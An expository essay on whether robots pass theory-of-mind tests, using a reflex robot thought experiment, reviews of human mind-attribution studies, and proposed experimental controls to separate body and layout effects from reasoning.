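The robot can therefore do only three things. If both sensors are lit or both are shaded, the wheels run at the same speed and the robot drives straight. If only the left sensor is lit, the left wheel runs faster and the robot turns right at (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. If only the right sensor is lit, it turns left at the same rate.

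What happens next depends on where the screen's shadow falls. Let *e* be the *x*-position of the screen's inner edge, the one nearer the middle of the arena. The lamp is 90 cm beyond the screen, so by similar triangles the edge of the shadow at height *y* lies at:

*x*<sub>shadow</sub> = *e*(200 − *y*)/90

With *e* = 5, the shadow begins 11.1 cm to the right of the midline at the robot's starting position and 8.9 cm to the right at *y* = 40.

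Suppose each sensor is 12 cm from the robot's midline. The right one starts in shade and the left one in light, so the robot turns right at once. By *y* = 40 it has turned about 42 degrees and is 15 cm to the right of where it started. It passes the trial and will do so every time the experimenter repeats it.

If the experimenter let the robot continue, its left sensor would soon enter the shadow too, and it would then drive straight and miss the food by about 17 cm. It would probably fail Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's stricter measure, which scores the first piece touched. But a builder could make it pass without changing the controller, by moving the food to a spot on the robot's path that is still behind the screen.

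### Small changes to the body and the screen

Now suppose the sensors are 8 cm from the midline and everything else stays the same. When the robot reaches *y* = 40, the shadow's edge is 8.9 cm from the midline, so both sensors have been lit throughout. The robot has driven straight towards the lamp it is supposed to avoid, and its score is at chance. One sensor would have entered the shadow at *y* = 56, so this robot would also have passed if the experimenter had scored its direction at *y* = 60 instead of 40.

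Moving the screen can have the same effect as moving the sensors. If the screen's inner edge is at *x* = 7 instead of 5, the shadow begins 15.6 cm from the midline at the start and 12.4 cm from it at *y* = 40. Even the robot with wide-set sensors then stays in the light, and its score falls to chance. With the edge at *x* = 3, the shadow begins 6.7 cm from the midline, so both robots turn right immediately and pass.

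In general, for a screen whose inner edge is to the right of the midline, a robot with sensors *s* cm from its own midline passes if:

*e* < 9*s*/16

The limit is 6.75 cm for the wide-set sensors and 4.5 cm for the narrow-set ones. None of these changes should matter to a subject that considers what the rival can see, because the right-hand food stays hidden from the rival throughout. The rival's line of sight to that food crosses the screen at *x* = 45, far from the edge that moves.

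On a real floor the results would be less clear-cut. The robot with narrow-set sensors misses the shadow by less than a centimetre at *y* = 40, so if it drifted about 1.3 degrees to the right, it would enter the shadow and pass. A similar drift to the left would still leave it with the coin toss. If small faults in its wheels made it drift far enough to the right on one run in five, it would score 60% instead of 50%. A real lamp would also blur the shadow's edge. With a lamp 2 cm wide, the blur at the starting line would be about 2.4 cm across, so a builder would need to test the sensors in place instead of relying on these figures.

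### Twenty passes out of twenty

An experimenter who saw the robot with wide-set sensors turn right every time might suspect that it simply pulls to the right. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's chimpanzees showed a similar side bias. The doors of their enclosure were off-centre, which left more room on one side, and the animals nearly always went to that side until the researchers built a wall to even up the space. The researchers also varied which side the barrier was on.

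The experimenter can apply the same check here by mirroring the screen, so that it runs from *x* = −70 to *x* = −5 and hides the left-hand food. The shadow then falls on the left sensor, and the robot turns left. Over 20 trials, ten with the screen on each side, this robot is correct every time, whereas one that always turned right would be correct only ten times.

If each choice were an independent coin toss, the probability of 20 correct choices would be:

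(1/2)<sup>20</sup> = 1/1,048,576

A robot choosing at random would make all 20 choices correctly about one time in a million, so the experimenter can safely rule out chance. But the result doesn't help distinguish a reflex from mind-reading, because either would produce 20 correct choices.

A score that is unlikely to arise by chance doesn't show that an animal knew what its rival could see. In one of Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's experiments, a chimpanzee called Brandy reached first for the food beside a transparent barrier on 14 of 19 trials. Tossing a coin would produce a score at least that high about 3% of the time. But a transparent barrier hides nothing, so Brandy could hardly have preferred that food because she knew her rival couldn't see it. Her score may have been luck, since the experiment tested six chimpanzees with four kinds of barrier, which gave 24 opportunities for an odd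 result.

### The transparent screen

An experimenter could also try the transparent barrier from the chimpanzee tests. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, reports that subordinates took significantly more of the hidden food than of the visible food when the barrier was opaque, but showed no significant preference when it was transparent. The first result came from eight animals and the second from ten. According to Call, the subordinates presumably knew the dominant could see through the transparent barrier.

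The robot with wide-set sensors gives the same pattern. When clear plastic replaces the opaque screen, the lamp shines through and lights both sensors, so the robot drives straight and chooses each piece half the time. A mind-reader should have no preference either, because the rival can now see both pieces. The robot passes this control too, although no part of it represents transparency or the rival's view.

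Call considered the transparent test particularly important because the chimpanzees had never encountered such a barrier while competing with each other, so they could not have learned how to respond to it in that setting. This is a good argument against a learned rule about barriers, but it does not rule out a reflex like the robot's. The robot has never encountered a screen of any kind and needs no such experience, because its response depends on whether light reaches its sensor.

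It would pass another of Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's controls as well. They turned an opaque barrier sideways next to the food, so that the food was close to a structure but in full view of the rival. In the imaginary arena, this could mean turning the screen edge-on at *x* = 70. Its shadow would then fall more than 80 cm to the robot's right, both sensors would stay lit, and the robot would again have no preference. The table compares the robot with an ideal mind-reader in each case:

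| Screen | Sensors' distance from midline (cm) | Shadow's edge from midline at the start and at *y* = 40 (cm) | Robot's course | Robot's score or preference | Mind-reader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, inner edge at *x* = 5 | 12 | 11.1, 8.9 | Right | 100% correct | Right |
| Opaque, inner edge at *x* = 5 | 8 | 11.1, 8.9 | Straight | 50% correct | Right |
| Opaque, inner edge at *x* = 7 | 12 | 15.6, 12.4 | Straight | 50% correct | Right |
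| Opaque, inner edge at *x* = 3 | 12 or 8 | 6.7, 5.3 | Right | 100% correct | Right |
| Mirrored, inner edge at *x* = −5 | 12 | 11.1, 8.9, on the left | Left | 100% correct | Left |
| Transparent, inner edge at *x* = 5 | 12 | No shadow | Straight | No preference | No preference |
| Opaque, edge-on at *x* = 70 | 12 | More than 80 | Straight | No preference | No preference |

An experimenter who tested only the robot with wide-set sensors, and only with the screen at *x* = 5, would see that robot match the mind-reader with the opaque screen, with the mirrored screen and in both controls.

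### Lines of sight run both ways

The robot does so well because light travels along the same straight line in either direction. The rival's eyes are next to the lamp, so the rival can see any sensor the lamp can shine on. A screen that blocks the light also blocks the rival's view, while clear plastic blocks neither. Each reading therefore depends on whether something blocks the rival's view of a particular place, which is what the test is about.

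But that place is where the sensor sits, not where the food is. The readings match the right answer only because one screen shades both. At *y* = 100 the shadow runs from about *x* = 6 to *x* = 78, which covers the hidden food, and it widens towards the robot until it also covers the right sensor. When the experimenter moves the screen's edge to *x* = 7, the food stays in the shadow but the sensor does not, so the readings no longer match the right answer.

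The lamp isn't essential, though one could object that it makes the problem too easy because real rivals don't light up the things they can see. A builder could replace each light sensor with a small camera that outputs 1 when it detects the rival's face and 0 when it doesn't. The robot would behave the same way, because a camera with a clear view of the rival's eyes is also in view of those eyes. Any subject that can see its rival before choosing has access to this kind of cue.

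The robot responds to its own sensors, which a defender could argue is a limited way of responding to what the rival can see. But it has no information about the relation between the rival and the food, and it would make the same turn if there were no food. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues say in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* that researchers must rule out the possibility that a subject relies only on its own mental state. The robot is an even simpler case, because it relies only on its own sensor readings.

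Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli raised a similar possibility for living animals. They suggested that in an earlier experiment, which used a wall instead of a barrier, a subordinate might have gone to the food beside the wall to hide from the rival, not because the rival had failed to see that food. The robot shows that a preference for shaded places would be enough to produce such a choice.

This does not mean that chimpanzees choose food this way. On some of the original trials the rival's door stayed shut, and the robot would fail these because it would have no light to steer by. Other explanations of the chimpanzees' behaviour also have problems. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli proposed that subordinates prefer food near walls and other structures, but their apes showed no reliable preference for food beside any of the barriers.

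Space also affects the chimpanzees and the robot for different reasons. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's arena measured 2.6 by 1.8 metres, compared with 3 by 3 metres in the original study, and their pieces of food were closer together. Braeuer and colleagues suggest that space affects how intensely chimpanzees compete, and so which strategy they use. The robot has no strategy to change, but a difference of two centimetres affects its behaviour by determining whether a sensor is in the light.

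### What a trained agent adds

Simulated agents can do this kind of task in many more arrangements than the robot can. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained neural networks by trial and error on a grid with one piece of food and a dominant agent. A network gained 1,000 points for taking food the dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 if the dominant agent could see the food. The food and the dominant agent could appear anywhere in a five-by-five area, and there were more than 20,000 possible starting arrangements.

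The best network saw the grid from its own position and moved relative to the direction it was facing. It took the food in 93% of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it should not have taken it. The reflex robot could not do this. The arena had no screens to cast shadows, and what the dominant could see depended on which way it was facing.

The networks also had a memory, and their input included the dominant's position and orientation and the food's location whenever these were in view. A network could learn from this information a behaviour rule to avoid food in front of the dominant. Labash and colleagues could tell from the inner layers of most of their networks whether the dominant saw the food. Those networks therefore contained information about the relation between the dominant and the food, which the reflex robot lacks, but this does not show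 that they represented seeing as a mental state.

Labash and colleagues cautiously called the result "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that an agent behaves as if it knows what another can see, but only after extensive training on the same task. Their networks trained for 20 million steps. The reflex robot needs no training, but only because its builder placed the sensors to suit one particular screen.

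## How do a robot's appearance and setting lead people to credit it with a mind?

People credit even very simple things with minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved in and around a box with an opening. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters with motives, who chased, bullied or hid from one another. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so their movement must have suggested the motives.

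Mind attribution is an observer's judgement that a system has mental states. People would probably credit the imaginary robot that steers by its rival's lamp with a mind, since it keeps turning towards the food its rival cannot see. Real robots often also have eyes, a voice and a human shape, and people may read or hear a description of a robot before they meet it. All of these can affect what people conclude, even when the robot's program stays the same.

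### Using the intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics, and someone taking the design stance works from what its builder designed it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance works out what the system would sensibly do if it had beliefs and desires.

The intentional and design stances can lead to the same prediction, as the imaginary robot with wide-set sensors shows. An observer who takes the intentional stance supposes that the robot wants food and knows which piece the rival cannot see, and so predicts a right turn. One who takes the design stance also predicts a right turn, because the left sensor is lit and the right one is shaded. The first observer's prediction is correct only while the screen and the sensors happen to line up. If the builder moves each sensor 4 cm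 inwards, the robot drives straight on, but that observer has no reason to change the prediction.

People can take the intentional stance toward a robot without believing that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that they knew of no evidence that believing a robot's mental states are real makes people better or worse at predicting its behavior.

Attributing a belief to a robot seems to be the same as believing that the robot has it. Suppose a viewer says "it thinks the ball is under the cup" but doesn't believe that the robot thinks anything. Her words alone don't make this an attribution, because she could say them as a joke.

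A viewer who says a robot has a mind may accept the claim without believing it, as people accept a premise for the sake of argument. She might also mean that it is true within a story, use it as shorthand for something about the program, or have no settled view. All of these viewers could tick the same box on a questionnaire. Their answers therefore do little to show that they believe robots have minds, so researchers have a good reason to ask what viewers mean.

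### A scripted pass

Viewers can be impressed when a robot passes a theory-of-mind test even if it didn't work out the answer itself. Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues, in *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, showed 60 people an online video of a NAO robot in a version of the Sally-Anne task. One experimenter put a ball under a cup and left, and another then moved it under a bag. The robot said where the ball was, where it had been, and where the first experimenter would look for it. In half of the video's versions, its last answer was "She will look under the cup", and in the other half it named the bag. The researchers had scripted both answers.

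Viewers who saw the pass rated the robot as more intelligent than those who saw the failure. Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen viewer of the pass had about a 71% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the failure, counting ties as half. The other differences are given here as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of ratings within the groups, where 0.8 or more is usually called large. *d* was about 0.9 for the robot's ability to predict what people think and 0.6 for its ability to adapt to what they think.

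The rating for identifying individuals, which included remembering who people are and working out which people know each other, rose even more, with a *d* of about 1.1. Viewers may have reasoned that a robot has to tell people apart to keep track of who saw what. This robot hadn't kept track of anything, so that reasoning didn't apply to it. A single scripted sentence led viewers to credit it with abilities that the video never tested.

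Ratings of animacy, or how alive and lifelike the robot seemed, did not differ significantly, so the viewers could evidently think a robot cleverer without finding it more alive. Before hearing the last answer, 45 of the 60 viewers predicted that the robot would correctly say "under the cup". They may have expected this because it had already answered two questions about the ball correctly.

### The same body, behaving differently

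Marchesi and colleagues developed the InStance Test in 2019 to measure whether people take the intentional stance towards a robot. It has 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a child. Each comes with two descriptions, one mechanical and one that mentions mental states, and people move a slider towards the one they prefer. In an example from Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*, iCub picks up a tool, and the two descriptions are that it "grasped the closest object" and that it "was fascinated by tool use". A score of 0 means that someone always fully preferred the mechanical description, and 100 the mental one.

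In 2022 the same group reported a study of whether watching short films alongside iCub changed these scores. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) describe that study, which took place in Italy, and repeat it in Singapore in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*. One version of the robot greeted people, asked their names, made eye contact and reacted to the films with sounds of sadness, awe or happiness. The other talked about calibrating itself, made repetitive movements and beeped. People took half of the test before the films and half afterwards.

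| Country | Robot's behaviour | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.7 | 54.1 | +12.4 |
| Italy | Machine-like | 43.4 | 45.0 | +1.6 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.8 | 48.6 | +5.9 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.9 | 43.0 | −0.9 |

The robot's body was the same throughout, so the change in scores must come from its behaviour. This behaviour accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The rise in Singapore was less than half the rise in Italy, although the two countries did not differ significantly.

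We can't tell which part of the human-like behaviour mattered, because the robot combined the greeting, the eye contact and the emotional reactions. Some of it also came from people, since an actor had recorded the voice and a hidden experimenter chose when to play the greetings, an arrangement researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. The Singapore result also leaves out 20 people from the human-like group, because the robot's joints failed or it could not recognise faces behind masks. Someone who met the robot outside a laboratory would see those failures, and might well be less inclined to credit it with a mind.

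Live Science overstated the results when it said the higher scores mean that people "believed that the robot had its own thoughts and desires". The average in Singapore stayed slightly on the mechanical side of the scale even after the human-like robot, and in Italy it ended only just past the middle. Also, people taking the test choose the description they prefer, and someone can prefer the livelier one without believing it.

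### Different bodies and different descriptions

Researchers broadly agree that people see more human qualities in a robot that looks more human, according to *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020). In one experiment the paper cites, by Broadbent and colleagues (2013), people perceived more mind in a robot when its display showed a more humanlike face.

Appearance may matter less when robots give similar social cues. Another set of experiments compared a human with three robots that differed in how human they looked, using five tests that included a false-belief test, a white-lie test and the reading of emotion from a face or voice. People seemed to attribute mental states to the human and all three robots to a similar degree, as long as the social cues were similar and easy to interpret. But on two of the tests, only about 10 to 20% of people explained what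 they saw in mental or emotional terms. With so few such answers, a real difference between bodies would be hard to detect on those tests.

A robot doesn't need a human shape for people to credit it with a mind. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) mentions anecdotal reports of soldiers holding funerals with full military honours for helper robots that displayed very limited mental capacities. Shared danger and months of use could produce that attachment whatever the robot looked like. The iCub study did not settle what a human shape adds to human-like behaviour. Its researchers told Live Science that it was hard to predict how people would respond to a less human-looking robot, and that they hoped to repeat the experiments with robots of other shapes and sizes.

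Children can judge similar-looking robots differently depending on how the robots' minds are described. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged six to nine pictures of four NAO robots that were identical except for their colour. The researchers said that one robot could understand and remember things, one could feel happy, sad or loving, one could feel hunger and pain, and the fourth could do none of this. In the first of three studies, with 95 children, the three robots described as having some kind of mind each scored about 1.9 out of 3 for similarity to the child, while the fourth scored 0.4. The children rated the robot described as having emotions as the nicest.

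Some of these results follow directly from the wording. The researchers told the children that each of the first three robots could do certain things "like you", and that the fourth could do none of the things they could do. The robot with emotions also knew "what's nice and what's mean". Less obviously, children from about the age of eight wanted to learn more from the robot that could understand things than from the one with bodily feelings. Since the researchers told the children what kind of mind, if any, each robot had, the study shows how children use a belief about a robot's mind once they have it, but offers little evidence about how its appearance might lead them to that belief.

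### From abilities to a mind

People who think a robot can do clever things may still deny that it has a mind. In the comparison of three robots and a human, indirect signs that people attributed mental states to the robot were not associated with whether they said outright that it had a mind.

Koban and Banks found a stronger connection when they asked about abilities directly. They combined six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or met the same humanoid robot, Ray, while a hidden person controlled it. People rated Ray on three groups of abilities using seven-point scales, then answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. In five of the six studies, between 38% and 56% said yes.

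Ratings of Ray's capacity for feeling best predicted this answer. Among people whose other ratings were the same, those who rated this capacity one point higher had 1.76 times the odds of saying yes, equivalent to a chance of about 64% rather than 50%. Ratings of basic abilities, such as perceiving, remembering and moving, were weaker predictors, with odds 1.40 times as high for each point. Ratings of social and moral abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not reliably predict the answer.

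Those social abilities are the closest of the three groups to theory of mind. In two of the studies, people took part in or watched tests of whether they attributed mental states to Ray, and again only the ratings of feeling predicted the answer. An observer can therefore accept that a robot understands others and still say it has no mind, or believe it has a mind because it seems to feel. This fits the result with the scripted NAO, which seemed cleverer after passing but no more alive.

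Koban and Banks cannot tell whether people decided that Ray had a mind because it seemed to have feelings, or first decided that it had a mind and then adjusted their ratings to match. Participants gave both answers after seeing the robot, and the researchers did not vary how emotional it appeared.

### Eyes that may not see

It is natural to judge what a robot can see by looking at its eyes, as we usually do with people, but a builder can put a robot's sensors anywhere and can add eyes that detect nothing. Leonardo had a face but found people and objects with the help of motion-capture cameras, so those cameras might still have detected something hidden from its face. iCub has cameras in its eyes, but the researchers had switched them off in the machine-like version of the film study.

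Suppose a builder fixed a doll's head with large eyes to the imaginary robot that steers by lamplight. An observer would probably use the head's position to judge what the robot could see, and might blindfold the doll to check. The robot would perform just as well with the blindfold on, so an observer who did not know about the sensors could easily conclude that it remembered the scene or had worked out where the food was. However, a piece of tape over the left sensor, 12 cm to one side of the head, would stop the robot from turning.

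People can also be wrong about what a sensor detects. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested this in four experiments with 155 people, using videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot with a head and large eyes. In the first, someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved a ball from one basket to another. An experimenter then asked the robot where the ball was. Before the robot pointed, an eye tracker recorded which of its arms participants looked at, to show where they expected it to point.

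When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as if it had not seen the move. When the curtain was transparent, 6 of 10 expected it to point to the new basket and 4 to the old one. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people tend to assume a robot perceives much as they do. The opaque-curtain result is weak evidence for this, because anyone who knows that ordinary cameras cannot see through thick cloth would make the same prediction. The transparent-curtain result doesn't support it, but ten people are too few to rule it out.

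The second experiment used the opaque curtain with noisy baskets, so that a person in the robot's place could have followed the ball by ear. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight people with usable glance data expected the robot to have heard the move. However, they also report that all eight looked at the left arm, which in their design would mean the opposite. The result is hard to rely on until someone resolves the contradiction.

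In the third experiment, the robot behaved in ways people would not expect. It pointed to the right basket despite the opaque curtain, or to the wrong one despite the transparent curtain. Most of the improvement in people's predictions came after a single demonstration: 26% were correct on the first trial, 64% were correct on the second, and between 69% and 75% were correct on the next three.

Thellman and Ziemke take this to mean that people can "tune in" to what a robot perceives. But the ball changed baskets on every trial, so the robot's answers alternated between left and right. A participant could have predicted them with the behaviour rule "it will use the other arm this time", without considering what the robot could see.

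Telling people about the robot's senses did not clearly improve their predictions overall. In the fourth experiment, one group read on the screen before each trial what the robot could or could not perceive. They made 24 correct predictions out of 38, compared with 16 out of 36 in a group that read nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The information clearly helped in one case, when it said that the robot could see through structures that are opaque to humans. In all four experiments, only about 38% of participants on a typical trial looked at either arm in time to count, so small effects would have gone unnoticed. All the videos also showed the same robot, so the experiments could not measure how much its eyes and head contributed.

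The uncertainty affects even the plain Sally-Anne task. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that some adults failed a version in which a robot played Sally. These adults may have lost track of what the robot had seen. But some may have thought the robot could detect the object some other way, such as through a camera elsewhere in the room. If so, they were wrong about the robot's sensors, and it would be unfair to count their answer as a failure to understand false beliefs.

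### On a screen and in the room

Much of this evidence comes from people who watched a video or looked at pictures. Wallkötter and colleagues tested whether such results hold when people meet the robot in person. They first ran two experiments online. In one, people saw a picture of a NAO robot with a description that suggested either a high or a low degree of mind. In the other, they watched videos of the robot playing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a partner. In the social version, the robot said "we", looked up at its partner, scratched its head as if thinking and said it really enjoyed the game. In the non-social version, it looked only at the game and told its partner they were the 27th person to play.

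Then 99 students in Sweden read one of the descriptions and played the game with one version of the robot. People in all three experiments rated the robot's mental capacities on a five-point scale:

| Setting | What differed | People | Lower and higher averages | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, picture | Description | 77 | 2.14, 2.79 | 0.76 |
| Online, video | Behaviour | 62 | 1.79, 2.39 | 0.82 |
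| In person | Description | 99 | 2.31, 2.50 | 0.24 |
| In person | Behaviour | 99 | 2.31, 2.50 | 0.24 |

Neither effect was statistically significant in person. (The two values of 0.24 come from the published averages and spreads.) Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a live meeting offers so many other cues that a description or a few gestures count for less. Someone who has spent most of 25 minutes with a robot has heard its motors and seen how it handles a real game, so a paragraph read beforehand is only one of the things they can judge it by.

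The online results may also have been unusually strong. In the first experiment, the description and the questions were on the same page, so people could read about the robot's abilities just before rating them. In the second, 170 of the 232 respondents failed an attention check, and the rest may have watched the robot more closely than most people would.

It is too early to say that the effects disappear in person, though. With 99 people, a *d* of 0.24 has a confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.64, so a moderate effect is still possible. When Wallkötter and colleagues compared the settings directly, they found no significant difference in how much the description or the behaviour mattered. They thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. The settings also differed in other ways, since the online participants were paid workers who only watched, while the students took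 part in the game.

In *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025), 98 people worked on a task with a robot in person. With some participants, the robot noticed and corrected their false beliefs, while with others it followed their mistaken instructions. The two groups did not differ in how far they attributed mental states to the robot or in how much they trusted it. By contrast, the scripted NAO shown on video received clearly higher ratings when it answered correctly. The comparison isn't exact, because the NAO that failed gave an obviously wrong answer, while a robot that follows mistaken instructions may not seem to have failed.

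The main contrary result comes from the iCub study, in which the robot's behaviour changed people's scores in person, in two countries. This study may have found an effect where the NAO study did not because the two versions of the iCub differed more. One laughed and gasped at the films and the other beeped, whereas both versions of the NAO spoke, gestured and gave sensible advice about the puzzle. The iCub participants also only had to watch films beside the robot, which left them free to notice how it reacted.

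Eye contact may affect people's attention only when the robot is physically present. Marchesi and colleagues describe an experiment in which iCub looked towards one of two screens just before a letter appeared on one of them. The robot looked the right way only half the time, so its gaze didn't predict where the letter would appear. People still identified the letter 5 to 11 milliseconds faster when it appeared where the robot was looking, and 14 to 17 milliseconds faster if the robot had first looked them in the eye. In other experiments that showed the robot's face only on a screen, its gaze still drew people's attention, but eye contact beforehand made no difference. As with the arrow in the dot-counting task, a shift of attention doesn't mean that people thought the robot saw anything. But a test using only video would have missed the effect of eye contact, and meeting a robot in person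 may hide the effect of a description.

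## Which controls separate body and layout effects from reasoning about minds?

No single control separates body and layout effects from reasoning about minds, but an experimenter can change the robot's program, its body, the arena or the rival's past while keeping the rest the same. Each change tests a different explanation for a pass. The table lists five controls for a robot that has passed a theory-of-mind test. The second column assumes that the result favours the robot, for example that a reflex robot fails the same test or that the original robot still passes in a new body.

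| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run a reflex robot in the same body and layout | That this reflex, body and layout are enough for a pass | A better reflex, or a behaviour rule with memory |
| Put the same controller in a different body | That the pass depends on one arrangement of sensors and wheels | A behaviour rule that works in both bodies |
| Keep the body and change the layout | That the pass depends on one arrangement of screens, lights and starting positions | A behaviour rule that works in every layout tried |
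| Remove the memory, or the part said to model others | That the rest of the robot can pass without it | Whether that part represents mental states or only observable facts |
| Test situations withheld from training | That the robot learned only the answers to its training trials | A broad behaviour rule |

### Choosing a fair baseline

To find the reflex baseline, the builder takes the robot that passed and replaces its program with a fixed rule that maps current sensor readings to motor commands. The builder then reruns the same trials with the same sensors, wheels and arena. In the imaginary arena where a screen shaded one sensor, the baseline was 100%, so no score there could be evidence of reasoning.

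The reflex version's score shows only how well a robot can do without reasoning. If the original robot scores 90% and the reflex version 85%, the original may still have reasoned on every trial, so the five-point difference doesn't measure how much reasoning contributed.

The choice of reflex matters too, because a poor one will fail almost any test and make the original robot look clever. A fair baseline is the best reflex that a serious search can find, perhaps by simulated evolution, though a better one may still exist. The experimenter should also score fixed strategies such as "always go left". In *Experimental design and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) guard against the strategy of always taking the small treat in their simulated feeding test. If there are five boxes, they make the large treat worth more than five times as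 much as the small one. Otherwise, a subject might do best with this strategy, without considering the rival.

The rat-pup robots at UC Davis are a partial precedent for such a baseline, although their task did not depend on what anyone else saw or knew.

### Changing the body or the room

A robot can fail in a new body for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018) point out in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* that a motor signal that makes one arm grasp a cup will not work in an arm with a different shape and muscles. Likewise, a robot that tracks its rival's beliefs accurately could miss the food because it cannot steer its new body.

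The experimenter can first check that the robot can steer its new body by having it fetch visible food with no rival present. If it succeeds at that and fails only when the rival's view matters, poor steering is an unlikely explanation. Practice in the new body is also reasonable, but the rival should be absent, or the robot may learn a new behaviour rule from the rewards.

Small changes are often the most useful. For example, moving the imaginary robot's sensors by 4 cm cut its score to chance. In simulation, the body can also change during a run. The robots in Bongard (2011) changed from eel-like to upright and legged as they moved. A controller that works throughout such a change cannot depend on one body shape.

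Layout includes details that experimenters may not think to report, such as the floor. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe experiments with Puppy, a four-legged robot with motors in its hips and sensors in its hips, knees and feet. The researchers measured how much each signal helped predict the others a moment later. When Puppy bounded to the right on slippery plastic foil, its motor signals helped predict the readings from its hind knees and left foot. When it used the same gait on Styrofoam and rubber, the connection to the left foot disappeared and one to the left knee became dominant.

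A reflex robot that used such readings could therefore behave differently after the laboratory changed its flooring. To detect this dependence, the experimenter needs some layout changes that alter what the rival can see and some that do not. A robot that reasons about the rival's mind should change its choice only in response to the first kind.

### Separating a cue from what it signals

In most tests, a rival that can see the food also shows some cue, such as an open eye or a face turned towards the food. The experimenter has to separate the two to find out whether the robot responds to the cue or to what the rival can see.

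Suppose the rival in the imaginary arena is a robot that sees through a camera, with its lamp next to the camera. The experimenter moves the lamp 30 cm to the left, as the subject sees it, without moving the camera. The rival still cannot see the right-hand food, so the correct choice is the same. But both of the reflex robot's sensors are now lit, and its score falls to chance. If the lamp is 125 cm to the right instead, the screen shades the left sensor at the start, and the reflex robot turns towards the food its rival can see. This consistent error is more informative than a chance score, because a robot that was merely confused would choose at random.

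Moving the lamp would still not reveal whether the robot is following a rule to avoid any food in a clear line with the camera. A stricter test changes only what the rival saw before the trial. Hare and colleagues did this in 2001 by shutting the dominant chimpanzee's door while they hid the food.

No reflex robot can pass such a test if the experimenter runs it properly. Say the robot should take a piece of food when the rival is uninformed and leave it when the rival is informed, and half the trials are of each kind. When the robot starts to move, it is in the same position in both conditions and the scene is identical. Its sensors give the same readings *s*, so its rule *m* = *f*(*s*) gives the same command. It then moves in the same way, gets the same new readings, and so on until it chooses. Random wheel slip may vary its path, but not differently in the two conditions. If it takes the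 food with probability *p* in one condition, it does so with probability *p* in the other, and its average score is:

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

This holds for every rule *f* and every body.

It does require the same starting position. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, simulated an agent with a reactive controller in two tasks that seemed to need internal states. In one, the agent had to orient itself visually despite an inversion of its sensory input, and in the other it had to tell objects apart. They explain its performance partly by its recent history of interactions with its surroundings. In the feeding test, if a reflex robot moved during the hiding, its position could likewise carry information about the past.

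The experimenter should therefore switch the motors off during the hiding and return the robot to a measured position before each choice. The battery also needs the same charge each time, since its charge can carry information about the past. Testing a memoryless robot is a good way to find unintended cues in the arena. If it still scores above chance, something there must differ between the conditions, perhaps a lid that someone leaves slightly open.

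A robot can easily pass using a behaviour rule and one bit of memory, *h*. The bit is 1 if the robot's camera detected the rival's face while the food was being hidden, and 0 otherwise. The robot takes the food when *h* = 0. This bit records something visible and need not represent what the rival knows.

### New situations and missing parts

Michelson and colleagues propose several changes that would defeat such a simple rule. In one, several rivals wait in separate rooms, some of them see the food go into a box, and only one rival then comes out. A single bit recording that a rival saw the food is no longer enough, because the robot has to keep track of who saw what. Another change is to vary the cause of the rival's ignorance, using a closed door in some trials and a rival that faces away in others. A robot that learned a rule about doors will fail when the rival faces away.

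The experimenter can also give the rival unusual preferences, so that it goes for the smaller treat or even an empty box. Another option is to keep the rival's beliefs the same and reverse the subject's best response. Normally the subject should avoid the box the rival is going to. In the reversed version, the treat stays in place after the rival reaches it and becomes more valuable, so the subject should go to the same box. In both versions the subject must decide before it can see where the rival is heading.

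These changes are most useful in combinations that the robot has not practised. Suppose three things can block a rival's view (a door, a box or facing away) and two responses can be correct (avoiding the rival's box or following the rival to it), giving six combinations. The robot trains on both responses with the door, but only on avoiding with the box and with facing away. The experimenter saves the other two combinations for the test. A robot that learned a separate response for each combination will have no learned response for these two, whereas one that records "this rival missed it" in the same way whatever blocked the view can apply what it learned with the door.

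Success in new situations shows that the robot's method generalizes, but it doesn't show that the method represents a mental state. The goggles test partly addresses this problem.

A failure in a new situation can be ambiguous too, because the robot may not know that curtains hide things. Michelson and colleagues include tutorial stages that teach a simulated agent how doors, boxes and curtains work. They also follow Penn and Povinelli in requiring the agent to learn to collect food alone and to give way to a dominant rival before the critical trials begin. The 2022 paper describes the design but reports no scores.

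Disabling part of a robot tests whether the robot needs that part to pass. Researchers switched off perspective taking in Leonardo and cut network connections in the blindfold robots. But disabling a part can also cause general damage. If the robot also fails to find food when it is alone, the missing part may have handled navigation or attention rather than reasoning about other agents.

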